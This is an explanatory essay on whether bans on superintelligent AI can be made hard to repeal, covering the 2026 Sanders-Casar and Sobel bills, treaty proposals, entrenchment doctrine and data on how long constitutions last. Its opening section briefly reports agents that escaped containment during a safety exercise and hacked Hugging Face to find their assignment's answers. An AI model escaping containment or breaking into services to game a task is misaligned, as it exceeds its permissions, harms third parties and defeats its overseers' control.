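# Can bans on advanced AI development be protected against future repeal?

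## What it would mean to entrench a ban on advanced AI

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human performance in most or all intellectual domains, though legal drafts each define it slightly differently. Some AI researchers, campaign groups and legislators want governments to ban its development. Their main worry is loss of control, which more people came to share or hear about after events in 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one event that Senator Sanders cited when he announced his bill, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. By the end of September, bills to ban superintelligence were before the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Researchers had already drafted treaties that would extend a ban to other countries.

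Some of these proposals are meant to be permanent. But legislatures routinely undo what earlier ones did, and the voters, companies and governments of 2050 may want superintelligence more than those of 2026 do, or may find it far cheaper to build. The standard legal response is entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. A rule can also last for decades without special legal protection because interests, institutions or habits keep it in place. This functional entrenchment depends on politics rather than on how the law is drafted.

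### The levels of entrenchment

An ordinary statute is not entrenched. The legislature can repeal it by the same procedure it used to pass it, which in the United States means a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Even this gives a ban some protection, since its defenders only have to block a repeal at one of those points. But an election that gives the ban's opponents both chambers and the presidency would be enough to end it. Some statutes are weaker still because they contain a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

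A legislature can try to strengthen a statute by including a rule about its repeal. Typically, the rule requires a supermajority, which is a share of the vote above one half, such as two thirds. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, sets a related condition. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes one or more laws with listed contents, including a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium. Those contents also include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, protection against higher electricity bills, and a power for affected communities to reject a data center. Under its terms, a later Congress that only wanted to allow the data centers would have to pass all the other measures too. Constitutional doctrine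 determines whether a later Congress must respect such a condition or can ignore it and pass a one-line repeal, and therefore whether this level of entrenchment exists in American law at all.

A constitutional provision is harder to remove than a statute because most constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws. In the United States, an amendment usually requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose it and three quarters of the states, 38 of 50, to ratify it. A ban would have to meet the same requirements to be adopted, and a movement able to do that would have had little trouble passing a statute years earlier. None of the proposals described below is a constitutional amendment.

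The strictest form of entrenchment in a national constitution is an unamendable clause, also called an eternity clause, which cannot be changed through the amendment procedure. Germany's Basic Law has one that protects human dignity and the democratic order, among other things. Even with such a clause, a country can still replace its whole constitution, and judges can read the clause narrowly.

Treaties do not fit neatly on this scale, because a treaty binds a government to other governments rather than to its own earlier decisions. If a legislature repeals a ban that a treaty requires, the state breaches its obligations to other states and may face sanctions or lose other governments' trust. However, treaties often allow a state to withdraw lawfully after giving notice. Arms control treaties commonly contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself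 that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A treaty can therefore be much harder to abandon than a statute, or a good deal easier to abandon than a constitution, depending on how the other parties would respond.

### Text, compliance and effect

A ban can last in at least three senses: its text survives, people obey it, and it still stops what it was meant to stop. All the devices above protect the text, but they do much less to ensure that people obey the ban or that it remains effective.

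A government that dislikes a ban can leave the text in place but remove its effect by reinterpreting it, redefining its terms or not enforcing it. This is known as hollowing out. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British bill, would leave some room for this. A government minister would write the regulations that tell AI developers which precautions to take, and would decide which suppliers of computing power to monitor. The minister would have to lay before Parliament a reasoned statement that the precautions are adequate, and review it at least every six months. But a minister who wrote weak regulations and a complacent statement could still make the Act much less effective without Parliament ever voting on the ban itself.

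A ban can also fail even if its text never changes and everyone obeys it, because the technology can change until the legal definition no longer covers dangerous systems. The risk is clearest with a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train an AI system. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The measure is convenient because an inspector can estimate it from the chips a developer owns and how long they run. But if better methods later produce the same abilities with a tenth of the arithmetic, a developer can build the dangerous system while staying under the limit. A ban could instead define the forbidden system by what it can do. That definition would stay useful for longer, but someone would have to test for the ability, preferably before the system is built.

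### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, the bill would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

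The ban would be "permanent" only in the sense that it has no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline of the bill published by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers the definition, the pause, the new agency, the penalties and the diplomacy, but contains no expiry date, scheduled review of the ban or special procedure for repeal. Under this outline, the ban would be an ordinary statute that a later Congress could repeal by ordinary majorities.

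The pause in Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would end without another vote in Congress. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A president hostile to the law could not end the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, because the pause would stay legally in force, though nobody would be there to enforce it. A president who wanted the pause over would do better to staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules. If the department became established, its employees, its budget and the companies holding its charters might all give later politicians reasons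 to leave the system alone, which is how functional entrenchment usually begins.

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The outline of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. Stan reports that the bill as introduced requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. A system that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few would be covered by the outline but might not be covered by the bill. A future Congress could narrow the ban in the same way, by changing a definition without formally repealing the law.

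The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine, quotes its provisions on "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Since the sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research, the article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. If that reading is right, the ban would begin with powerful opponents who had lost something they already owned, which would make it harder to sustain a law that depends on ordinary majorities to survive.

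### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member outside the government make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

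ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally or recklessly working to develop one would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for individuals. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

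ControlAI's draft has no sunset clause, no review of the ban itself and no provision on repeal. It does schedule reviews of nearly everything around the ban: the register of computing suppliers at least every 12 months, the assessment of precautions at least every six months, and the government's emergency plans once a year. Emergency orders to individual developers would lapse after six months unless the minister renewed them, so ControlAI used expiry dates elsewhere and chose not to put one on the prohibition. Proof of safety would not exempt a developer from the prohibition, and neither would an intention to bring benefits or compliance with an industry code for managing the risk. The ban would have no end date, but it would be an ordinary Act of Parliament, which a later Parliament could repeal.

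The draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It lists what the agreement should contain, including verification, the admission of new members and pressure on states that stay out. The list does not cover how long the agreement should last or how a member could leave.

### Bans with a condition for ending

Proposals from scientists and researchers are mostly less absolute than the two bills. The best known is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Sanders quotes in the findings of his data center bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did more than 800 other prominent figures, according to a commentary that one of them wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, together with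 "strong public buy-in". The ban would therefore last for an unknown period rather than permanently. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. That is reasonable in a petition, but a legislature that adopted the wording would have to settle both points.

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture had drafted a treaty that went into more detail about how a ban would work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the upper limit, which Miotti expected would have to fall as methods improved. A new international agency would study how to control very powerful AI. The same agency would judge whether it had succeeded, and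 could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

Miotti's draft also contains a second ban. Separately from the compute limit, states would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence outright, and the article that lets the agency lift the limit does not mention this prohibition. The preamble suggests that Miotti did not intend the ban to be permanent, since it refers to creating such systems once the international community is confident of controlling them. But a state that wanted to keep the outright ban after the agency had lifted the limit would have the stronger argument from the text. A state could more easily leave the treaty, using a supreme-interests clause that requires six months' notice.

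The most recent of these texts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips to verify the limits, and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction, geopolitical instability and malicious use. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if states carried it out today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

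### The dispute over permanence

People who agree that superintelligence is dangerous still disagree about whether a ban should be permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a federal AI agency, came out against the American bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He rejects a permanent ban that one country imposes only on itself. Casar has since used more conditional language. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and he said in an interview that Reason links to that such work could not go on unchecked "until we have better control on the situation".

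Three ideas from political philosophy recur in these arguments. Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices to guard against a foreseen error. It is the natural defence of a permanent ban, because legislators who expect their successors to give in to commercial or military pressure have a reason to restrict what those successors can do. The dead hand objection is that past generations have no right to bind living people with laws they cannot change. Supporters of a ban can appeal to option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, though it seems at first to favour Marcus. If, as Sobel argued for PoliticsHome, nobody would control a superintelligence once it existed, building one could close off more choices than any statute.

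### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law as of early December 2026. The American bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, and President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI. In Britain, private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

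More than 70 members of the two Houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September asking him to back Sobel's bill and push for a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20, Stan reports. The government declined to support the bill. Its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Ministers are, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

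## Whether lawmakers can legally bind their successors

The American and British bills to ban superintelligence contain no special procedure for their own repeal. Their drafters could have added one, such as a two-thirds vote requirement, but a later legislature in either country could almost certainly ignore it. A constitutional ban would be much harder to undo, although declaring it unamendable would add less protection than one might expect.

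### Why statutes do not bind later legislatures

Under a long-standing British rule, one Parliament cannot bind a later one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". Anthony Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, quotes this line along with Blackstone's authority, Cicero, who held that whoever repeals a law also repeals any clause in it against repeal. Blackstone reasoned that Parliament is sovereign and has no superior, but an earlier Parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior.

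A. V. Dicey restated the rule that Parliament cannot bind its successors in 1885, but he had to account for statutes that seemed to contradict it. Parliament had protected the Acts of 1706 and 1800, which created the unions with Scotland and Ireland, against later repeal. Dicey answered that nineteenth-century Parliaments had legislated contrary to them anyway. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, take the same history as evidence that the protection succeeded, since the protected terms outlived many constitutions. Both readings can be true, because the terms lasted a long time but Parliament departed from them when it wanted to.

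In the United States, a written constitution binds legislatures, but a legislature cannot bind its successors by statute. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such an attempt in *Newton v. Commissioners*. In 1846 Ohio's legislature provided that the seat of Mahoning County would be "permanently established" at Canfield once the townspeople had posted a bond and donated land. They did so, and built a courthouse for more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature passed an act moving the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed, which they did. Canfield's side argued that the state had made a contract. The Court held that this was a public matter on which one legislature had no power to bind the next. It added that Ohio had never promised to keep the seat at Canfield in perpetuity.

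*Stone v. Mississippi*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the same term, involved a ban. In 1867, Mississippi sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, then adopted a constitution that prohibited lotteries. The company argued that the state was breaking its contract, but the Court sided with the state: "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals." Campaigners could cite this principle to defend a ban that overrides earlier permissions, but it would equally allow a later legislature to lift the ban.

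Both disputes were about alleged contracts. In *Pinckney v. Peeler* (2021), South Carolina's supreme court ruled on an actual supermajority requirement. The state's legislature had removed the Confederate flag from the capitol in 2000 and, in exchange, protected various monuments and place names. The law required a two-thirds vote of each house to amend or repeal it. As Anthony Sanders recounts, the court struck down this requirement because the legislature acts by majority vote unless a constitution provides otherwise, and left the protection for monuments in place. The court was applying state law, but the US Supreme Court treated the rule against binding successors as an axiom in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). An AI ban with a similar clause would probably remain in force as an ordinary law that a simple majority could repeal.

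The same doctrine applies to the proposed data center moratorium, which would bar construction until Congress passed a list of other measures. The legal scholar Julian Eule called this preconditional entrenchment, because it allows change only after a specified event. In *Manigault v. Springs* (1905), the US Supreme Court considered a South Carolina law that required a petition before the legislature could approve certain works on a creek. The legislature had approved a project without a petition, and the Court held that it could repeal, amend or disregard its own earlier requirement. A later Congress could therefore end the moratorium without passing any of the other measures.

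The moratorium's requirement of a law that "expressly terminates" it could still have a modest effect. When two statutes conflict and the later one doesn't mention the earlier one, courts must decide whether Congress meant to repeal anything. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act, for instance, applies to later federal laws unless they explicitly exclude it. Similar wording in an AI ban might keep a court from reading an unrelated technology bill as an accidental repeal, but it would not stop Congress from repealing the ban deliberately.

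### The case for letting legislatures entrench laws

Posner and Vermeule want to abolish the rule that lawmakers cannot bind their successors. They first answer the claim that an entrenched statute is logically impossible. Suppose a statute contains a ban and a provision that only two thirds of each house may repeal the ban. A simple majority can repeal the provision, since nothing protects it, and then repeal the ban. Adding a second provision to protect the first does not prevent this two-step repeal, because the majority can start with the second. Posner and Vermeule's solution is to require two thirds to repeal either the ban or the provision itself, which leaves no unprotected part for a majority to remove first.

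Posner and Vermeule also argue that nobody has found a good reason for the rule against entrenchment. The Constitution explicitly prohibits some kinds of law, such as those that punish acts that were legal at the time, but it doesn't explicitly prohibit entrenching statutes. Congress may also use a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless a later Congress renews it. Posner and Vermeule see no principled difference between that and a clause that prevents a later Congress from voting to repeal a law.

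They also compare two ways Congress could keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban them and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel. Both would make it harder for a later majority to let cyclists in, yet nobody thinks laying gravel is unconstitutional. An AI equivalent would be dismantling data centers, which a later government could legally rebuild, but only at great expense.

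One argument for letting lawmakers bind their successors rests largely on precommitment. Members of Congress may agree that some military bases should close, but each expects to give in once constituents protest. They can all gain by limiting their own later choices.

The law professors John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky reply that the Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules, and that a later Congress would lose this power if an earlier one could fix its voting rule. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, finds the argument circular. The Constitution does not specify whether a house may make rules that outlast it, and forbidding such rules would reduce the earlier house's power instead. Roberts and Chemerinsky make a better practical objection, that entrenchment magnifies the effects of "temporary radical majorities". A Congress that could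 lock in an AI ban could also lock in a right to build superintelligence, and the companies that want such a right have money to spend on lobbying.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), Rappaport and McGinnis argue that the Constitution's original meaning prohibits entrenched statutes, which would let Congress pass what amount to constitutional amendments by majority vote. Posner and Vermeule reject the comparison because an entrenched statute would still have to obey the Constitution, and an amendment could still override it. Rappaport and McGinnis also propose a test for when entrenchment is desirable: a law should generally need as large a majority to pass as to repeal. A ban that passed by 51 votes to 49 but needed a two-thirds vote to repeal would fail that test.

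The case for entrenchment is weakest on enforcement. Posner and Vermeule maintain that a later Congress would act illegally if it broke an entrenched statute, but they take no position on whether courts should stop it. Sterk (2003) argues that this omission makes their case incoherent. Doran doubts that anyone could stop a later Congress, since each house is the judge of its own procedure. If a later Congress repealed the ban by simple majority and treated the repeal as valid, the two-thirds rule would have no practical force. Posner and Vermeule may well be right that the traditional rule against entrenchment is poorly justified, but a campaigner would gain little from a clause that works only while later legislators choose to respect it.

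Doran thinks scholars should pay more attention to what he calls soft entrenchment, meaning anything that makes a law harder for a later majority to change without strictly preventing the change. The Senate filibuster is an example. Ending debate on most bills takes three fifths of the Senate, so 41 senators could often protect an AI ban from repeal. A Senate majority can change that rule, but it has to be willing to lose the filibuster for other purposes as well. American law is stricter about formal entrenchment than about functional entrenchment, and Levinson and Sachs (2015) call the case for that difference "uneasy".

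### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, Congress tried to protect an institution from future Congresses. The Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to limit spending on Medicare, the federal health program for older people. If spending growth exceeded a target, the board would recommend cuts. The cuts would take effect unless three fifths of Congress approved another plan with the same savings, according to AJMC's *Goodbye IPAB Budget Act Shuts the Door on Unimplemented ACA Piece* (2018). As with the base closures, legislators who expected to give in to doctors and hospitals handed the decision to people who did not face election.

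The Act also restricted how Congress could abolish the board, providing for a special joint resolution to discontinue its process. Twenty-five Republican senators sponsored such a resolution on 1 February 2017, but it died in committee (LegiScan, *US SJR17*, 2017). Opponents then used ordinary legislation, and in November the House took up a bill to repeal the provisions that had created the board (Congressional Record, *Protecting Seniors' Access to Medicare Act of 2017*, 2017). The repeal became law as part of a budget bill that President Trump signed on 9 February 2018, according to ASA (2018), an association of anesthesiologists that had lobbied against the board.

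Congress did not have to satisfy the special procedure because, as in Cicero's argument, it could repeal the statute that contained the procedure. The episode is weaker evidence of how well such a device would protect a popular law. The board never began work and the medical professions were almost united against it, so it had almost no functional entrenchment to make up for its weak legal protection. No court had to rule on the restrictions.

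Congress has treated limits on its own spending similarly. In 2011 it capped part of the federal budget for ten years, with automatic cuts if later Congresses exceeded the caps. Doran describes how three successive Congresses relaxed the caps, in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Each did so by amending the 2011 law, without needing to argue that it was invalid.

### Amending the amendment clause

Constitutions offer stronger protection because a legislature cannot override their amendment rules with an ordinary law. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes entrenchment that ranges from provisional to permanent. Article V of the US Constitution contains examples of both. In addition to requiring supermajorities for any amendment, it protected two clauses from amendment until 1808, and it still guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it.

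Lawyers have long asked whether the two-step repeal would also work on Article V, which protects equal votes in the Senate but does not expressly protect the sentence that does so. On a literal reading, the country could first delete that sentence by ordinary amendment and then change the Senate. Posner and Vermeule object that this would have made the guarantee worthless to the small states that demanded it in 1787, so the framers cannot have understood it that way. Their argument is reasonable but untested, and it depends on what people intended. The route has worked in other countries. In 1989, for example, Portugal revised matters that its constitution had placed beyond amendment.

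Another question is whether an amendment clause can lawfully change itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross treated this as a problem in logic. Suppose Article V requires the consent of 38 states, and 38 states consent to an amendment that raises the number to 45. The new rule is valid only because the old one authorized it. But the new rule contradicts the old one, and the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contradict its premise. Ross also thought that a legal rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself. To solve these problems, he proposed an unwritten higher rule that requires people to obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

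Peter Suber, an American philosopher who wrote a 1990 book on the paradox, replied that countries do amend their amendment clauses and that their legal systems keep working. In his view, such a change is valid because officials and citizens accept it, whether or not it follows logically from the earlier rule.

The dispute affects how to draft a permanent ban. If Ross is right about self-reference, a clause that declares itself unamendable gains no protection by doing so, and the two-step route stays open. If Suber is right, the clause can work, but only while the people who run the legal system accept it. Under either view, no wording would stop a country determined to drop the ban.

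### Courts that strike down amendments

In some countries judges enforce limits on amendment, and the best-known example is India. Although India's constitution has no eternity clause, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) that Parliament may amend any part of it but may not destroy its basic structure. The majority reasoned that when a constitution is amended, the same constitution must still exist afterwards. Judges have since decided case by case what belongs to the basic structure, including democracy, secularism, federalism and judicial review.

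Parliament tried to remove this limit in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills* (1980) the Court struck those provisions down, reasoning that a body with limited power cannot use that power to make itself unlimited. The ruling in effect prevented Parliament from first abolishing the limit and then doing what the limit had prohibited.

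The doctrine would give much less help to a technology ban. It protects the features that make a constitution what it is, and a ban on one kind of machine is unlikely to count as one unless judges came to believe that superintelligence would end self-government. If the ban were added by amendment, a court would also need a reason why the amending power could create it but not remove it. Clauses that were in a constitution from the start, such as Germany's, do not face that objection.

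### A worked example: an unamendable American ban

Suppose that two thirds of both houses of Congress propose the following amendment and 38 states ratify it:

- Section 1. No person or government may develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States.
- Section 2. Congress shall have power to enforce this article by legislation.
- Section 3. No amendment may alter or repeal this article, including this section.

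**Direct repeal.** Congress and 38 states could later adopt an amendment repealing the one that banned advanced AI development, as the Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition. Section 3 of the ban would forbid this. But any 13 states can already block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, so Section 3 would matter only if the ban's defenders had failed to get 13 states to refuse. They would then have to ask the Supreme Court to overrule a supermajority as large as the one that adopted the ban. The Court has never struck down a ratified amendment. The defenders could cite the guarantee of equal votes in the Senate to argue that the Constitution permits unamendable rules. Their opponents would answer that the framers put that guarantee in the original document, whereas Section 3 is part of an amendment, like the one that repealed it.

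If Section 3 left out its last three words, opponents could lawfully repeal Section 3 first and then Section 1. Those words make the first step as unlawful as repealing Section 1 directly, unless a court agrees with Ross that the self-reference is meaningless. The difference matters more legally than politically, because both steps need the same majorities, and a movement that could win the first vote could probably win the second soon afterwards.

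**A new constitution.** Two thirds of the states can require Congress to call a convention. Its proposals would normally need the approval of 38 states, but the convention might not respect that requirement. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, described the union as perpetual and allowed changes only if every state legislature agreed. The convention of 1787 wrote a replacement that took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Replacing the current Constitution this way would violate its rules, but the courts that could have enforced those rules would then get their authority from the new constitution.

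**Judicial reinterpretation.** Five of the nine justices could decide that "superintelligence" means only a system that surpasses humans at every task, or that "develop" does not include research. The ruling would be lawful in the sense that no higher court could reverse it, and Section 3 would not apply because the text would be unchanged. *Radical Constitutional Change* (Prakash and Sunstein, 2025) describes moments in American history when lawyers discarded apparently settled principles as mistaken or even illegitimate. Section 3 would also make the ruling harder to overturn, because the ban's supporters could not add a clearer definition without altering the article, which Section 3 forbids. They would also be unable to update the original definition if it became out of date.

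**Non-enforcement.** Section 2 allows Congress to enforce the ban but does not require it to. A simple majority in each house, with the president's signature, could repeal the criminal penalties or stop funding inspectors. Posner and Vermeule list similar ways around the bicycle ban in their imaginary park, such as reclassifying newer bicycles as "shmicycles", telling the police to concentrate on litter, or giving fined cyclists a tax cut. They trust judges to recognize such evasions, as judges already do in tax cases. A court might well strike down a statute that redefined superintelligence to exclude every system anyone wanted to build. It could do much less about a small budget or a lack of prosecutions, because American courts generally do not let private citizens sue to have someone else prosecuted. A president who openly refused to enforce the ban would arguably breach the constitutional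 duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but one who quietly gave other crimes priority would be hard to challenge and would not need any state's approval.

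## How long constitutions and entrenched clauses last: the data

Many countries replace their constitutions often, and a replacement could remove even an unamendable ban. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, while the United States has replaced its national constitution only once. Researchers have good data on how long constitutions last, which gives a first estimate of how long a constitutional ban might last. They know much less about how long individual clauses last, although that matters more here.

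### The lifespan of a constitution

Most of the evidence comes from a project by the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the law professor Tom Ginsburg. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), reports that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. As they mention in the introduction, Thomas Jefferson happened to propose that constitutions expire after the same period.

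An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), sets out the method. The researchers tried to list every constitution that independent states other than the United Kingdom had adopted since 1789. They found 792. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. They counted a change as an amendment if it followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it did not.

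The project's estimates have varied, partly because nobody knows how long the constitutions still in force will last. If a researcher in 2006 recorded six years as the full lifespan of a constitution adopted in 2000, constitutions would look more fragile than they are. A survival model treats that constitution as having lasted at least six years. With such a model, Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007 that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. They gave the mean lifespan as 17 years.

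Their 2006 draft of the same paper covered 736 constitutions and gave a mean of 14.9 years and a median of only eight, apparently as simple averages. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) reported an average of 16 years from about 760 constitutions. The estimates rose as the researchers added cases and changed their methods. However, Cambridge University Press says in its description of the book that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, which may be a misprint for nineteen or a figure left over from the earlier averages. Nineteen fits much better with the 2007 survival estimates.

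### The chance of lasting 50 or 100 years

If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean a yearly risk of about 3.6%. The chance of surviving *t* years would be (1/2)^(*t*/19), or about 16% for 50 years and 3% for 100.

These figures are a poor forecast for any particular country. By the same formula, a constitution would have about one chance in 5,700 of lasting as long as the American one has. The risk of a constitution ending seems to fall as it gets older. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins put the yearly risk at about 27 in 1,000 at age 15, when it peaks, and about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. At that lower rate, a 50-year-old constitution would have a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years.

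The exact rates should be treated with some caution. Even a constant yearly risk of 27 in 1,000 would leave about 59% of constitutions in force after 19 years, not half, so the curve and the 19-year median must come from different calculations. The ages of highest risk also changed between versions of the research, from the early forties in 2006 to about ten and thirty-five in 2007. Unstable countries lose their constitutions early, so the old ones are mostly in stable countries, and the fall in risk need not mean that age itself protects a constitution.

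How long constitutions last also varies widely with region and wealth. In the 2007 data, they lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but 12.4 years in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. In an interview with Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert gives an average of 43 years for democracies. Woodward-Burns writes in *American Reconstitution* that American state constitutions last about 70 years on average.

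The table shows how much the answer depends on the group chosen. Every row assumes that the risk is constant from year to year. Where the source gives an average lifespan, the yearly risk is one divided by that average.

| Constitution | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 more years | Chance of lasting 100 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any country, median of 19 years | 3.6% | 16% | 3% |
| Democracy, average of 43 years | 2.3% | 31% | 10% |
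| American state, average of 70 years | 1.4% | 49% | 24% |
| Any country, already 50 years old | 2.0% | 36% | 13% |

Even the right row would give the odds that a constitution survives, not the odds for a ban inside it. A ban could outlive its constitution if the drafters of the next one kept it. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, where 1 would mean a perfect match. New constitutions therefore tend to resemble the ones they replace, and a popular ban might well carry over.

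A ban could also be repealed long before its constitution is replaced, as Prohibition was in the United States. The 2007 study counted 1,677 amendments, about two per constitution. By Woodward-Burns' count, the American states have had nearly 150 constitutions and 6,000 amendments, or about 40 amendments per constitution. The 70-year average life of a state constitution is therefore a poor guide to how long any one of its clauses will last.

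### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues argue that constitutions end mainly because of choices leaders make. A leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids can give up, change the constitution lawfully, or discard it. The easier the constitution is to change, the less reason the leader has to discard it. Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas was barred from re-election, so in 1937 he declared the three-year-old constitution void and wrote another. In the 1990s, a later Brazilian president who was also barred from re-election got the constitution then in force amended, and it survived.

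The statistics support this account. The researchers estimated how likely each constitution was to be amended under its own procedures, holding other conditions at their average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

Approval by voters or an elected convention also helped constitutions last in democracies, but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may be only for show. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, which surprised the researchers. The abstract of another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* names inclusive adoption, flexible amendment and specific drafting as the crucial features. Some findings differ between versions. The 2006 draft found no clear benefit from public approval, and it linked courts with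 the power of constitutional review to a higher risk of a constitution ending, whereas the 2007 paper linked them to a lower risk. Both versions found that flexible amendment helped constitutions last.

This is a problem for supporters of a permanent ban. Flexible constitutions last because politicians can remove the clauses that get in their way, and they could not remove an unamendable ban. If the rest of the constitution were flexible, few governments would replace the whole document just to get rid of the ban. But a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might, and leaders are most tempted to break constitutional limits during wars and other crises.

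Elkins and colleagues expect a rigid constitution to do well if it suits its society and technology changes slowly, and to do badly if change is rapid. They did not test this directly, but they cite Germany's 1871 constitution, which devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. An AI ban with a detailed technical definition could look just as dated, and probably sooner.

### Amendment rules and amendment habits

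The contrast between 70% and 13% depends on measuring how hard a constitution is to amend, and scholars disagree about how to do that. Two of the project's members, Ginsburg and Melton, later questioned how much the formal rules matter. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they argued that countries have an "amendment culture", a set of shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. That rate predicted constitutional change better than the amendment rule did.

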